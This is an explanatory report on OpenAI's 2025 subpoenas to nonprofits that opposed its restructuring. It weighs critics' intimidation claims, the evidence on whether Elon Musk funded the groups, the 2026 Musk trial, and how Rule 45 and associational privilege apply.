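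However, a subpoena is an odd way to create transparency. OpenAI's lawyers would have received the donors' names, but the public and the attorneys general might have learned nothing. A disclosure law would have covered groups that agreed with OpenAI as well as its critics.

### The complaints about CANI

CANI, the coalition behind AB 501, fit OpenAI's suspicions better than the other groups did. It was so new that it had not yet disclosed any funding in tax documents, and its registered agent was from a prominent law firm.

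O'Leary first wrote on OpenAI's behalf to CANI and its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, to request a meeting and the names of the group's funders, Politico reported on 1 May 2025 in *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal*. Her stated reason was that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's efforts. This was weak evidence of a link to Musk, since people who object to the same plan on the same legal grounds tend to sound alike. CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk funded the group. She said its funders included the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024, but she did not give a complete list.

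OpenAI also noticed that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street's former name.

OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI by July 2025, before it subpoenaed Encode. It then filed a complaint with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces lobbying and campaign finance rules. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) quotes O'Leary's claim that CANI had committed "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", California's main law on political disclosure. She asked the commission to investigate immediately. A complaint alone proves nothing, but it was a more suitable way to pursue her concern than a subpoena, because the commission exists to find out who pays for lobbying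 and can make groups disclose this publicly.

OpenAI was still suspicious of CANI in February 2026, when it complained about ballot measures on AI proposed by a Californian named Oldham. It asked for further investigation of his connections to the tech industry and questioned whether he had links to CANI. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) explains that Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, had filed a separate measure for CANI on the same day Oldham filed his. Oldham said he had never heard of the group. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, denied any association with his measures and said it opposed them. Oldham withdrew them in late February and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

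### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI continued to criticize Musk harshly after the dispute over the subpoenas. In January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case to trial, the company called the case part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On 6 April Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The nonprofits had lobbied the same two offices a year earlier.

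The trial opened on 27 April. Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict immediately. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, described the case as the work of a competitor who had not got his way.

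OpenAI won without having to prove that Musk had run a campaign against it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had chosen only three of Musk's claims for an early trial and left his other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. The jury therefore never considered the allegations OpenAI had used to justify its questions to the nonprofits.

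## The critics' case that the subpoenas were intimidation

The critics cite no internal OpenAI document that explains why the company sent the subpoenas. They infer its purpose from what it asked for and whom it asked. Their argument rests on three claims:

1. To find out whether Musk was behind these groups, OpenAI needed only one narrow question, and the groups would have answered it.
2. The recipients had all campaigned against the restructuring, but only Encode had filed anything in the lawsuit.
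3. Full answers would have given OpenAI the groups' conversations with legislators, journalists and its own former employees.

From these claims the critics conclude that OpenAI was really trying to frighten the groups, or at least to keep them busy.

Most of the people who call the subpoenas intimidation have a stake in the dispute. Nathan Calvin, Tyler Johnston and Judith Bell work for groups that received subpoenas, and Michael Page had campaigned with several of them. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told NBC News that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. OpenAI had not subpoenaed Public Citizen, but the group had also opposed the company's restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, seems to be the most detached of the subpoenas' critics.

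### One narrow question

Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish" and thought no more about it. He also told Field that OpenAI could have looked up The Midas Project's tax return. The group's small income limits how much Musk could have given, though it doesn't identify donors. The San Francisco Foundation and Ekō, which Emma Ruby-Sachs runs, say they had already answered the question.

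The critics are probably right that they would have answered an informal question, but an informal denial would not have ruled out money that came through an intermediary. OpenAI also asked about Musk in most of its requests to Encode. The critics' argument is stronger against the requests about Encode's funders, OpenAI's governance and the state bill SB 53. A search for Musk's money doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for every document Encode had about that bill.

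Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz describes as no friend of AI safety advocates, also told Jason Kwon that the requests Kwon had posted did not support his account.

Page argued that OpenAI could have learned who paid for Encode's work on the Musk case by reading Encode's brief. But the declaration in the brief covered only funding for the brief, and Kwon wanted to know who funded Encode as a whole.

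Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could also have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. This would have let the company pursue its questions without making small groups bear the cost. Nobody has reported that OpenAI made such an offer.

### What the recipients had in common

Page reviewed the public record of four recipients, Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST, and linked to each group's campaign against the restructuring. Ekō, for instance, had a web page on protecting OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Only Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, so Page called the lawsuit a "red herring".

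The San Francisco Foundation and CANI also fit the pattern. FLI fits less well because it is better known for its work on the risks of AI in general. Page also left out that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, was Encode's outside counsel on the brief. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have seen his name in the case.

OpenAI hardly disputes the pattern, since Kwon gave the campaigns as the reason for subpoenaing groups outside the case. If Musk had been secretly paying for opposition to the restructuring, the groups that opposed it were the obvious place to look for his money. OpenAI would therefore have subpoenaed the same groups under either side's account, so the list of recipients alone doesn't show which account is right.

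Page's stronger argument is that OpenAI gave no good reason to suspect these particular opponents. As far as he could see, its only basis was that they thought the conversion was against the public interest, which many people believed independently of Musk. He added that all four groups had publicly criticised Musk. The Midas Project, for example, had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", as Johnston reminded Kwon in a reply quoted by Landymore.

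In the same reply, Johnston objected to Kwon's remark that Johnston's group had "suddenly" appeared after Musk sued. He said the group was 19 months old, which means it started in about March 2024. That was within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon's chronology has some basis. But it was about half a year before the restructuring became public, so Johnston is unlikely to have founded the group to oppose the restructuring.

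It is harder to explain why some critics did not receive subpoenas. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on an effective altruism forum, starts with a Public Citizen letter from September 2024, three months before Encode filed its brief. Neither Public Citizen nor the Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had reported a subpoena by late October 2025. A company trying to scare off its opponents might be expected to subpoena both. Perhaps OpenAI picked groups that were easier to frighten and passed over Public Citizen because it has its own litigators. But that would make the long-established San Francisco Foundation a strange choice.

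Page also noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the case, and joked that her subpoena must be on its way. The comparison is weak because OpenAI had no reason to think a state official was working for Musk.

### Whom the documents would have exposed

The groups' files contained messages from people who had never expected OpenAI to read them. These people included The Midas Project's confidential sources and may have included people who had talked to Encode about SB 53. Mowshowitz thought the latter group probably included current and former OpenAI staff, because the bill protected whistleblowers. Neel Nanda, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, wrote that Kwon's defence did not explain why OpenAI wanted these conversations while legislators were still debating the bill.

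Bell called OpenAI's demand to the San Francisco Foundation a "fishing expedition" meant to find out what the foundation planned to do about the restructuring. Johnston guessed that OpenAI might have wanted to learn whom it "needed to buy off", or to bury his group in paperwork before the attorneys general decided. He introduced both guesses with "maybe" and has no direct evidence for either.

Full compliance would have exposed the groups' confidential conversations to OpenAI. Courts can issue protective orders that restrict access to sensitive documents, sometimes to the lawyers alone, but a former employee who had criticised OpenAI in confidence would take little comfort in knowing that only the company's lawyers could read the conversation. Grimmelmann expected the requests to be "chilling" because they would give so much information to such a powerful company. Requests are chilling in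 this sense when they make people hold back lawful speech for fear of the consequences.

It is less clear that OpenAI wanted to expose anyone. Lawyers in big commercial cases routinely make broad demands for documents, and these nearly always reach outsiders. Grimmelmann accepted that Kwon's approach might be appropriate in a fight between companies the size of X and OpenAI. But he called using it on nonprofits "really oppressive" and compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

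### Objections from people who knew OpenAI

Joshua Achiam was the most senior person at OpenAI to object publicly. He led its mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. He began his thread by saying he might be risking his whole career.

Achiam was worried about how his employer used its power, but he didn't accuse it of intimidation or give an inside account of why it had sent the subpoenas. He wrote that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it "ever even *seem[s]* to put the little guy in our crosshairs". He thought companies come to misuse power through many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenges, and he offered his thread as a challenge to this one. He didn't give his opinion of SB 53, but he praised Calvin for speaking up.

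Achiam compared the subpoenas with what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far, over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Some had faced losing their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024, and Achiam called him "genuinely heroic" for it. Achiam said he had been reassured at the time because OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it. Kwon, however, defended the subpoenas.

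Achiam was no ally of Musk. At the 2026 trial, he testified that Musk had called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. Several of those colleagues later gave him a golden statue of a donkey to thank him for standing up to Musk, according to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet The Paper.

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). It attributed the change to routine reorganisation, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. On 8 July, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th, after nine years. He said he had no particular reason, had been thinking about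 it for a long time and felt the moment was right. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among several people to leave the company's safety and alignment teams.

There is no evidence that this was punishment for his thread. OpenAI broke up the team about four months after he posted, and it gave him another prominent job. He didn't mention the subpoenas when he explained why he left.

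Two former insiders were blunter. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Her criticism covered more than the subpoenas, and she had lost a bitter dispute with Altman. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. If he was right, a small group of executives and lawyers made the decision, and it is weak evidence of what most of OpenAI's staff wanted.

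### Intimidation, fishing or careless lawyers

Critics often used "intimidation" for everything they disliked about the subpoenas, but they were making at least three different accusations.

Calvin and Weissman accused OpenAI of deliberate intimidation. Calvin called the Musk case a "pretext", implying that the company knew its stated reason was not the real one. In the week after Calvin's thread, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also questioned the motives of AI safety advocates. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some safety groups described his public remarks and OpenAI's as attempts to intimidate critics.

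Accusing OpenAI of a fishing expedition is less serious than accusing it of intimidation. A fishing expedition is lawyers' term for a broad demand for documents based on little more than a hope of finding something useful. OpenAI could have made such a demand even if it sincerely believed that Musk was behind the groups. Page considered this the "least bad" explanation, though he thought the result was the same because critics would still have to pay lawyers.

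Some of the critics' own remarks fit sincere suspicion on OpenAI's part better than a pretext. In September, Calvin said OpenAI's people seemed "to have a hard time believing" that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue, The Decoder reported. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused OpenAI of both "lawfare" and "paranoid accusations". But if OpenAI was paranoid about Musk, it really believed he was behind its critics and wasn't using him as an excuse. OpenAI could have been both suspicious and pleased to put pressure on the groups, but critics who argue this need evidence for the latter beyond the breadth of the requests.

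The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested that nobody at OpenAI may have planned any of this. The company could have hired lawyers who routinely use "scorched-earth tactics" and then failed to supervise them. He wasn't sure that this was any better, since a client is responsible for what its lawyers do. He compared it to the time a publication asked him, as a freelancer, to cover its legal bills if anyone sued over his article. Its lawyers had apparently suggested the clause and nobody had objected.

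Kwon's reply slightly supports Lee's theory. He wrote that OpenAI had "checked with" its outside law firm about the deputy's visit, which suggests that executives hadn't followed how the firm delivered the papers. Mowshowitz thought Kwon's defence ruled the theory out, because an executive who discovered that his lawyers had gone too far would have apologised. That seems too strong, since a company in the middle of a lawsuit has good reasons not to disown its lawyers, and Kwon may have approved of the requests only after he saw them. Still, careless lawyers can't be the whole explanation. Ann O'Leary had been asking about CANI's funders on OpenAI's behalf since the spring, so the company was interested in who funded its critics before the subpoenas went out.

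The critics also disagreed about how bad the tactics were. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, called Lee's use of "scorched earth" "extremely hyperbolic". Lee replied that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. Mowshowitz thought the phrase was only a bit exaggerated. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told OpenAI that it seemed to have overreached, then thanked it for using the courts "like a civilized institution". Bell thought the argument was drawing attention away from the restructuring, which she wanted people to talk about.

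## Evidence on whether Musk funded or directed the groups

Musk gave at least $10 million to one of the seven groups, FLI, most recently in 2021. There is no public evidence that he funded or directed the other six, though CANI has disclosed too little for anyone to be sure.

On a call with nonprofits that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, a company representative suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

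The dispute tends to conflate several kinds of connection between Musk and the groups. He could have paid a group or coordinated with it on what it would say and when. He and the group could also have wanted the same outcome without ever speaking, and a group could have filed a brief supporting his side of the lawsuit for its own reasons. Payment or coordination would support OpenAI's claim that a competitor was behind some of the opposition. Shared aims and a supportive brief are much weaker evidence, because anyone who thought the restructuring was unlawful would have agreed with Musk about that.

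| Group | Money from Musk | Contact with Musk or his lawyers | Filing in Musk's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | At least $10 million, ending in 2021 | Musk was an adviser in 2022 | None |
| Encode | None known; $250,000 from FLI | Its lawyers asked the parties, including Musk, to consent to its brief | Amicus brief |
| The Midas Project | None known | None known | None |
| Ekō | None known | None known; it has campaigned against him | None |
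| LASST | Denies any | Its founder was a lawyer on Encode's brief | None of its own |
| San Francisco Foundation | Denies any | Denies any relationship | None |
| CANI | Denies any; incomplete list of funders | None known | None |

### FLI

Musk has funded one of the best-known AI safety nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to the institute's *Finances*, he paid for its first programme of academic grants in AI safety, shortly after its founding in 2014. His foundation later gave FLI another $4 million, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), which described Musk as an adviser to the group. In a post that Mowshowitz collected, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond found it amusing that OpenAI thought Musk funded AI safety nonprofits at all, but these gifts show that he had.

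By the end of 2021, FLI hardly needed Musk's money. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a very large unconditional gift that year, and FLI kept part of it as an endowment. FLI's revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million and its expenses were $16.1 million, according to tax data published by ProPublica. The Musk Foundation's $4 million was less than 1% of that revenue.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has raised little since then. In an earlier edition of its accounts, it put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000, against spending of about $17 million, and said its endowment covered the difference. These figures are approximate and unaudited, but they make a significant gift from Musk very unlikely in 2024, the year the restructuring became public. For 2025, FLI reports audited spending of $46.2 million but describes its fundraising only as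 "limited".

FLI also refuses money from companies that are trying to build AGI, and names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them. The rule as written applies to companies, so it might not stop Musk from giving his own money. The income figures are better evidence that he was no longer funding FLI.

A past donor can still have influence, and Musk also backed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Outsiders cannot easily check FLI's statement that no donor affects its positions except Jaan Tallinn, one of its five directors. But Musk's support for the letter came more than a year before the fight over the restructuring, and there is no evidence that he took part in FLI's later work on OpenAI.

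### Encode's funding

Nathan Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode and that its staff have never spoken to him. The closest thing to a financial link is through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which on 1 February 2025 announced a $250,000 grant for Encode's general work, according to FLI's *Encode* (2025). The announcement came five weeks after Encode submitted its brief and six months before OpenAI subpoenaed it.

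Very little of that grant could have been Musk's money. His foundation supplied about 0.7% of FLI's 2021 revenue, so if that revenue is treated as a single pool, roughly $1,800 of the grant would be his. The calculation is crude, but a more careful one would not show that Musk was an important funder of Encode. The grant does give OpenAI a better reason for naming FLI in its requests, since Musk had funded FLI and FLI had funded Encode. Jason Kwon did not mention this connection when he defended the subpoena.

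Encode's *Donate* lists other funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at leading AI companies. That policy would rule out Musk, who runs xAI. Encode does take money from ordinary employees at all the leading AI companies, many of whom presumably own shares in their employers. Those companies include OpenAI, so these donations are poor evidence of a competitor's campaign.

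The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more relevant to Ann O'Leary's complaint that the critics' backers might own stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Most of its money has come from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, so her concern about conflicts of interest had some basis, at least in this case. But Tallinn had been involved in AI safety since FLI's founding, years before Anthropic existed, and his support for Encode is not evidence of a link to Musk.

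Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, while Michael Page thought it had done so in its brief. The brief names no donors and states only that nobody except Encode or its lawyers "made a monetary contribution intended to fund the preparation or submission of the brief".

Kwon was right about Encode's funding as a whole, while Page was right about the narrower question of who paid for the brief. Encode could have made its declaration truthfully even if a donor's money had indirectly helped, because a general-support grant can pay the salaries of people who work on a brief without being "intended to fund" it. Kwon's remark made Encode's funding sound more mysterious than it was, though, since FLI had announced its grant months before the subpoena.

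### Encode's contact with Musk's side

The only known contact between Encode and Musk's side was an email that Encode's lawyers sent before filing the brief, asking the parties whether they would consent to it. Such requests are normal practice, and OpenAI received the same one, so the email does not suggest a private arrangement.

Encode also did not need Musk's help to write the brief, which relied on public material such as OpenAI's tax return, its charter, court decisions and opinion polls. Even the 2022 message in which Sam Altman described the board's power to cancel equity came from OpenAI's website, where the company had published it two weeks earlier.

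Encode's main argument also went against Musk's interests. In December, it told the court that the nonprofit should not sell control over AGI at any price. Six weeks later, Musk's consortium tried to buy the nonprofit's assets, which that principle would have ruled out. Musk may not have planned the bid by December, but the brief is still more consistent with a group that wanted OpenAI to remain under nonprofit control than with one working for a would-be buyer.

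### The Midas Project's age and funding

Kwon said The Midas Project was "newly formed" after Musk sued. Whether that is accurate depends partly on which lawsuit he meant. Tyler Johnston says the group started in about March 2024. That was probably just after Musk's first lawsuit, but about five months before the federal one in which OpenAI issued the subpoenas.

Kwon was right that the group was young, and it may have started after Musk sued, as he said. But he was probably wrong to suggest that the lawsuit prompted its founding. Planning a nonprofit usually takes more than a few weeks, and this one also worked on other matters, such as a campaign about deepfakes that it ran with the advocacy group Accountable Tech.

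The Midas Project's finances do not look like those of a group backed by a billionaire. In *The Midas Project*, an appeal for funding, Johnston said that the group had about $50,000 in the bank and might close or change direction if its campaigns showed no clear impact. The group also refuses direct donations from companies in the industries it monitors, and donations from their leaders, which would exclude Musk.

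This evidence does not rule out a gift from Musk. The group's public filings do not name donors, and it reported income of under $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas, so even a small gift could have mattered. But if Musk did fund the group, he was secretly supporting one that publicly asked for modest sums and criticised how he ran xAI.

### Ekō, LASST and the San Francisco Foundation

Ekō says that over 70% of its money comes from small donors. The rest could include larger gifts, so this figure alone does not rule out funding from Musk. Ekō's campaigns against Musk are better evidence that he does not fund it. A donor might tolerate some criticism to make a group look independent, but it seems unlikely that Musk would pay for campaigns against himself in order to fight OpenAI.

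LASST denies any link to Musk. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, had worked on Encode's brief, which took a position Musk shared, but he did so as Encode's lawyer. The San Francisco Foundation, which began funding local nonprofits decades before Musk was born, had told OpenAI before the subpoena that it had no relationship with him.

The evidence consists mostly of the groups' own assurances, but OpenAI has not published anything that contradicts them. The groups' opposition to the restructuring is not a reason to disbelieve them.

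### CANI

CANI is harder to assess. The 2025 press reports name its president, Jeffrey Gardner, and its spokesperson, Becky Warren, but not its founders. Gardner lived in New York and taught preparation for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said one of its opponents was using him as a "prop" to "hide the true identity" of whoever was really in charge. OpenAI's most specific clue was that a company with "Tesla Place" in its name owned Gardner's home, but the company was named after a street.

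Warren's claim that Suchir Balaji's family helped fund CANI is plausible, because his mother later filed a ballot measure for the group. But without a full list of donors, outsiders cannot tell whether the funders Warren named were CANI's main supporters or only the ones the group was willing to disclose.

CANI was a new group with an unfamiliar president and undisclosed donors, so it could have been a front for someone or a small campaign whose supporters did not want a fight with OpenAI. The public facts gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for asking who funded CANI, but no good evidence that Musk did.

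### The 2026 trial

The trial of Musk's claims produced no known evidence that he had funded or directed the nonprofits' opposition to the restructuring. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes exhibits released between 29 April and 1 May. The exhibits seem to mention only one of the seven groups, FLI. It appears in a July 2018 email from Shivon Zilis, who told Musk that FLI was about to publish a letter on autonomous weapons, a cause he had supported before. The email shows that Musk and his staff followed FLI's work, but it predates the dispute over the restructuring by six years.

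Some exhibits make OpenAI's concern about indirect funding more understandable. They include a 2014 agreement for a philanthropic account in Musk's name at Vanguard Charitable and a 2017 application to open one for his foundation at Fidelity. With such an account, a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends grants to other nonprofits. The sponsor makes the grants, so public tax filings may not connect the donor to the final recipient. Musk's early gifts to OpenAI also passed through another nonprofit, YC Org, because OpenAI was not yet ready to receive donations.

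Tax records cannot rule out a gift from Musk to one of the seven groups. When Musk was leaving OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the company "to keep info flowing", and he told her to do so. These documents show that Musk sometimes worked through other people and organisations, but not that he did so with the nonprofits.

The nine advisory jurors did not need to consider any such campaign. They unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Michigan Public (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, and they did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, the argument that Musk's own misconduct should prevent him from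 winning. Law360 describes that defence as concerning his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, so even a ruling on it might have revealed nothing about the nonprofits.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune reported, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

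The verdict did not settle OpenAI's counterclaims, which the judge had left for a later stage. If OpenAI had evidence that Musk funded or directed the nonprofits, those claims would have been the natural place to use it.

### How much the lack of evidence proves

The absence of a link at trial is only weak evidence that none existed, because the trial concerned Musk's donations to OpenAI and the time he took to sue, and probably would not have exposed one. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone initially saw a 10% chance that Musk had secretly funded a particular group. If the trial had a 20% chance of revealing a real link, the absence of such evidence should lower that estimate only to about 8%. If the trial had an 80% chance of revealing it, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

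The unanswered requests are not evidence for or against Musk's involvement with the groups. Encode gave OpenAI no documents, so the lack of incriminating material from its files doesn't show whether any existed. Encode also had good reasons to refuse even if it had no ties to Musk to hide, because the requests covered its private work on SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's conduct is more informative. Its lawyers could seek evidence from Musk as well as from the nonprofits, and a secret payment would have left records on his side too. The company also had a strong reason to publicise any link it found. But when Kwon defended the subpoenas in October 2025, after discovery had closed, he wrote that OpenAI was "still" curious to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He is unlikely to have written that if the company had found proof. OpenAI might have had confidential evidence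 about another group that it could not publish, but nothing it has said publicly suggests this.

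## Whether the law entitled OpenAI to what it asked for

OpenAI did not show a link between Musk and the nonprofits, but it may still have had a right to ask them about one, because a party can use discovery to look for evidence it does not yet have. No judge is known to have ruled on these subpoenas, so the best guides are the federal rules and what judges did in similar disputes. Based on those, a court would probably have made Encode answer direct questions about Musk and denied most of OpenAI's other requests.

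### From subpoena to court order

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45*, a demand for a nonparty's documents can go through five steps:

1. A lawyer for one of the parties issues the subpoena without a judge's approval, but must take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden or expense on the recipient.
2. The recipient may object in writing. It has 14 days from delivery, or until the date for handing over the documents if that comes sooner.
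3. A timely objection suspends the duty to produce anything.
4. The lawyer can then negotiate, give up or file a motion to compel.
5. If a judge orders the recipient to produce documents, the order must protect it from significant expense.

Recipients usually object on grounds of privilege, relevance or burden, according to *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a guide by the law firm Potter Anderson. It cites a case in which a nonparty produced nothing but was not punished, because it had objected on time. A recipient that doesn't want to wait can file a motion to quash, and the judge must then cancel or narrow the subpoena if it demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

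A motion to compel normally goes to the federal court near the recipient, which may not be the court hearing the case. For Calvin that court was probably in Washington, DC, and for Johnston it was in Oklahoma. A judge there could have transferred the dispute to California, but only if the recipient agreed or the circumstances were exceptional. So OpenAI might have had to fight these groups in several cities, before judges who knew little about Musk's lawsuit.

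According to guidance on the U.S. Courts website, the protection from expense technically starts only once the recipient has objected and the other side has filed a motion to compel. Many courts then count the labour of finding and reviewing documents as an expense, as well as the cost of copying them. But if a company sends a broad subpoena and then ignores the objection, the protection never starts and the recipient pays its own lawyer. A judge can also sanction a lawyer who imposes an undue burden, though the recipient would generally have to go to court to ask for this.

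In the thread that Mowshowitz collected, Calvin wrote that OpenAI "had no legal right to ask for this information". That is a little too strong, because Rule 45 lets lawyers ask first and leaves judges to resolve disputes afterwards. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that OpenAI had no right to receive what it asked for.

### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 limits discovery to unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case.

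Relevance is a low bar, since a document does not have to prove anything by itself. Proportionality depends on whether the information is worth the trouble of producing it. Judges consider how important the issues are, how much money is at stake, who can get the information most easily, what the parties can afford and how much the information would help decide the case. They must also limit requests for material that a party could get more conveniently from someone else.

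Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links looked so speculative. On relevance alone, he probably goes too far. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on similar evidence in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Musk's political activities relevant to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors like OpenAI, and she called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue. A secret payment to a group fighting OpenAI's restructuring would have been much the same kind of evidence.

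His point about speculation is better. When the grounds for suspecting a payment are weak, a judge can expect less useful evidence from making a three-person nonprofit search its files.

### Associational privilege

A privilege can protect even relevant documents from disclosure. Associational privilege is First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. The First Amendment restrains only the government, but a court order to hand over documents is a government act even when a private company requested it.

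The privilege goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general wanted a list of the civil rights group's members in the state, who risked violence and losing their jobs if they were named. The Supreme Court blocked him because he had not shown that Alabama had an important need for such sensitive information, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Protected Donor Privacy. The IRS Didn't Get the Memo* (2026) explains.

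In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's practice of collecting the names of charities' major donors in bulk. The majority thought the state was interested less in investigating fraud than in "ease of administration", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Privacy*, an account by a group that campaigns on the subject. The state needed to tailor its demand narrowly to an important purpose, and it had not. (The Bonta who lost was the same attorney general who later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.)

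Both of those cases involved state officials. The Ninth Circuit's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is the leading authority in California on demands that a litigant makes of its political opponents. It arose from a challenge to Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in the state. The challengers sought the internal messages of the campaign behind the measure, and the appeals court sided with the campaign.

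Under *Perry*, a group that claims the privilege must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or from speaking freely within it. This is not difficult. One campaign leader's sworn statement that he would communicate very differently in future went a long way in *Perry* itself. The side that wants the documents then has to show three things:

- The information is highly relevant to the case, which is a stricter test than Rule 26.
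- The request is carefully tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with protected activity.
- The information is not available elsewhere.

*Perry* protects a campaign's private discussions of strategy and messaging, but not what it sends to voters. A later ruling in the same case extended the protection to private messages between allied organisations, according to the ACLU of Northern California, which had fought for that result. The ACLU then handed over documents anyway so that the case could proceed.

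Groups across the political spectrum rely on the decision. Right to Life of Idaho's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026), for instance, cites it on nearly half of its pages. Claiming the privilege still takes work, because a group usually has to list the documents it withholds. In *Feldman v AZ* (2017), a voting-rights case, Arizona officials used the other side's lists to choose which documents to dispute.

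The Supreme Court strengthened donors' privacy again on 29 April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women, for its donors' names, addresses and employers. A unanimous Court found that the subpoena had harmed the group as soon as it was issued, because it made people less likely to donate (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). The justices added that even an unenforced subpoena gives its targets "a very good reason to clam up" (quoted by publicdefenders.us). A promise to keep the names from the public did not remove the harm. First Choice could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a judge to enforce the subpoena.

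*First Choice* came too late for the seven groups, and it would have helped them only indirectly. The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and did not permanently bar New Jersey from getting the donors' names. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes it as a ruling on a state attorney general's investigatory subpoena, whereas OpenAI is a private company. It is less clear whether a subpoena from a company's lawyer counts as government action before a judge has acted on it. But after the ruling, a company that demands a critic's full donor list will struggle to argue that the demand discourages nobody.

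### Reporter's privilege

The Midas Project might also have claimed the reporter's privilege. Many federal courts let journalists withhold confidential sources and unpublished material in civil cases unless the other side has a strong need for the information and has already looked for it elsewhere.

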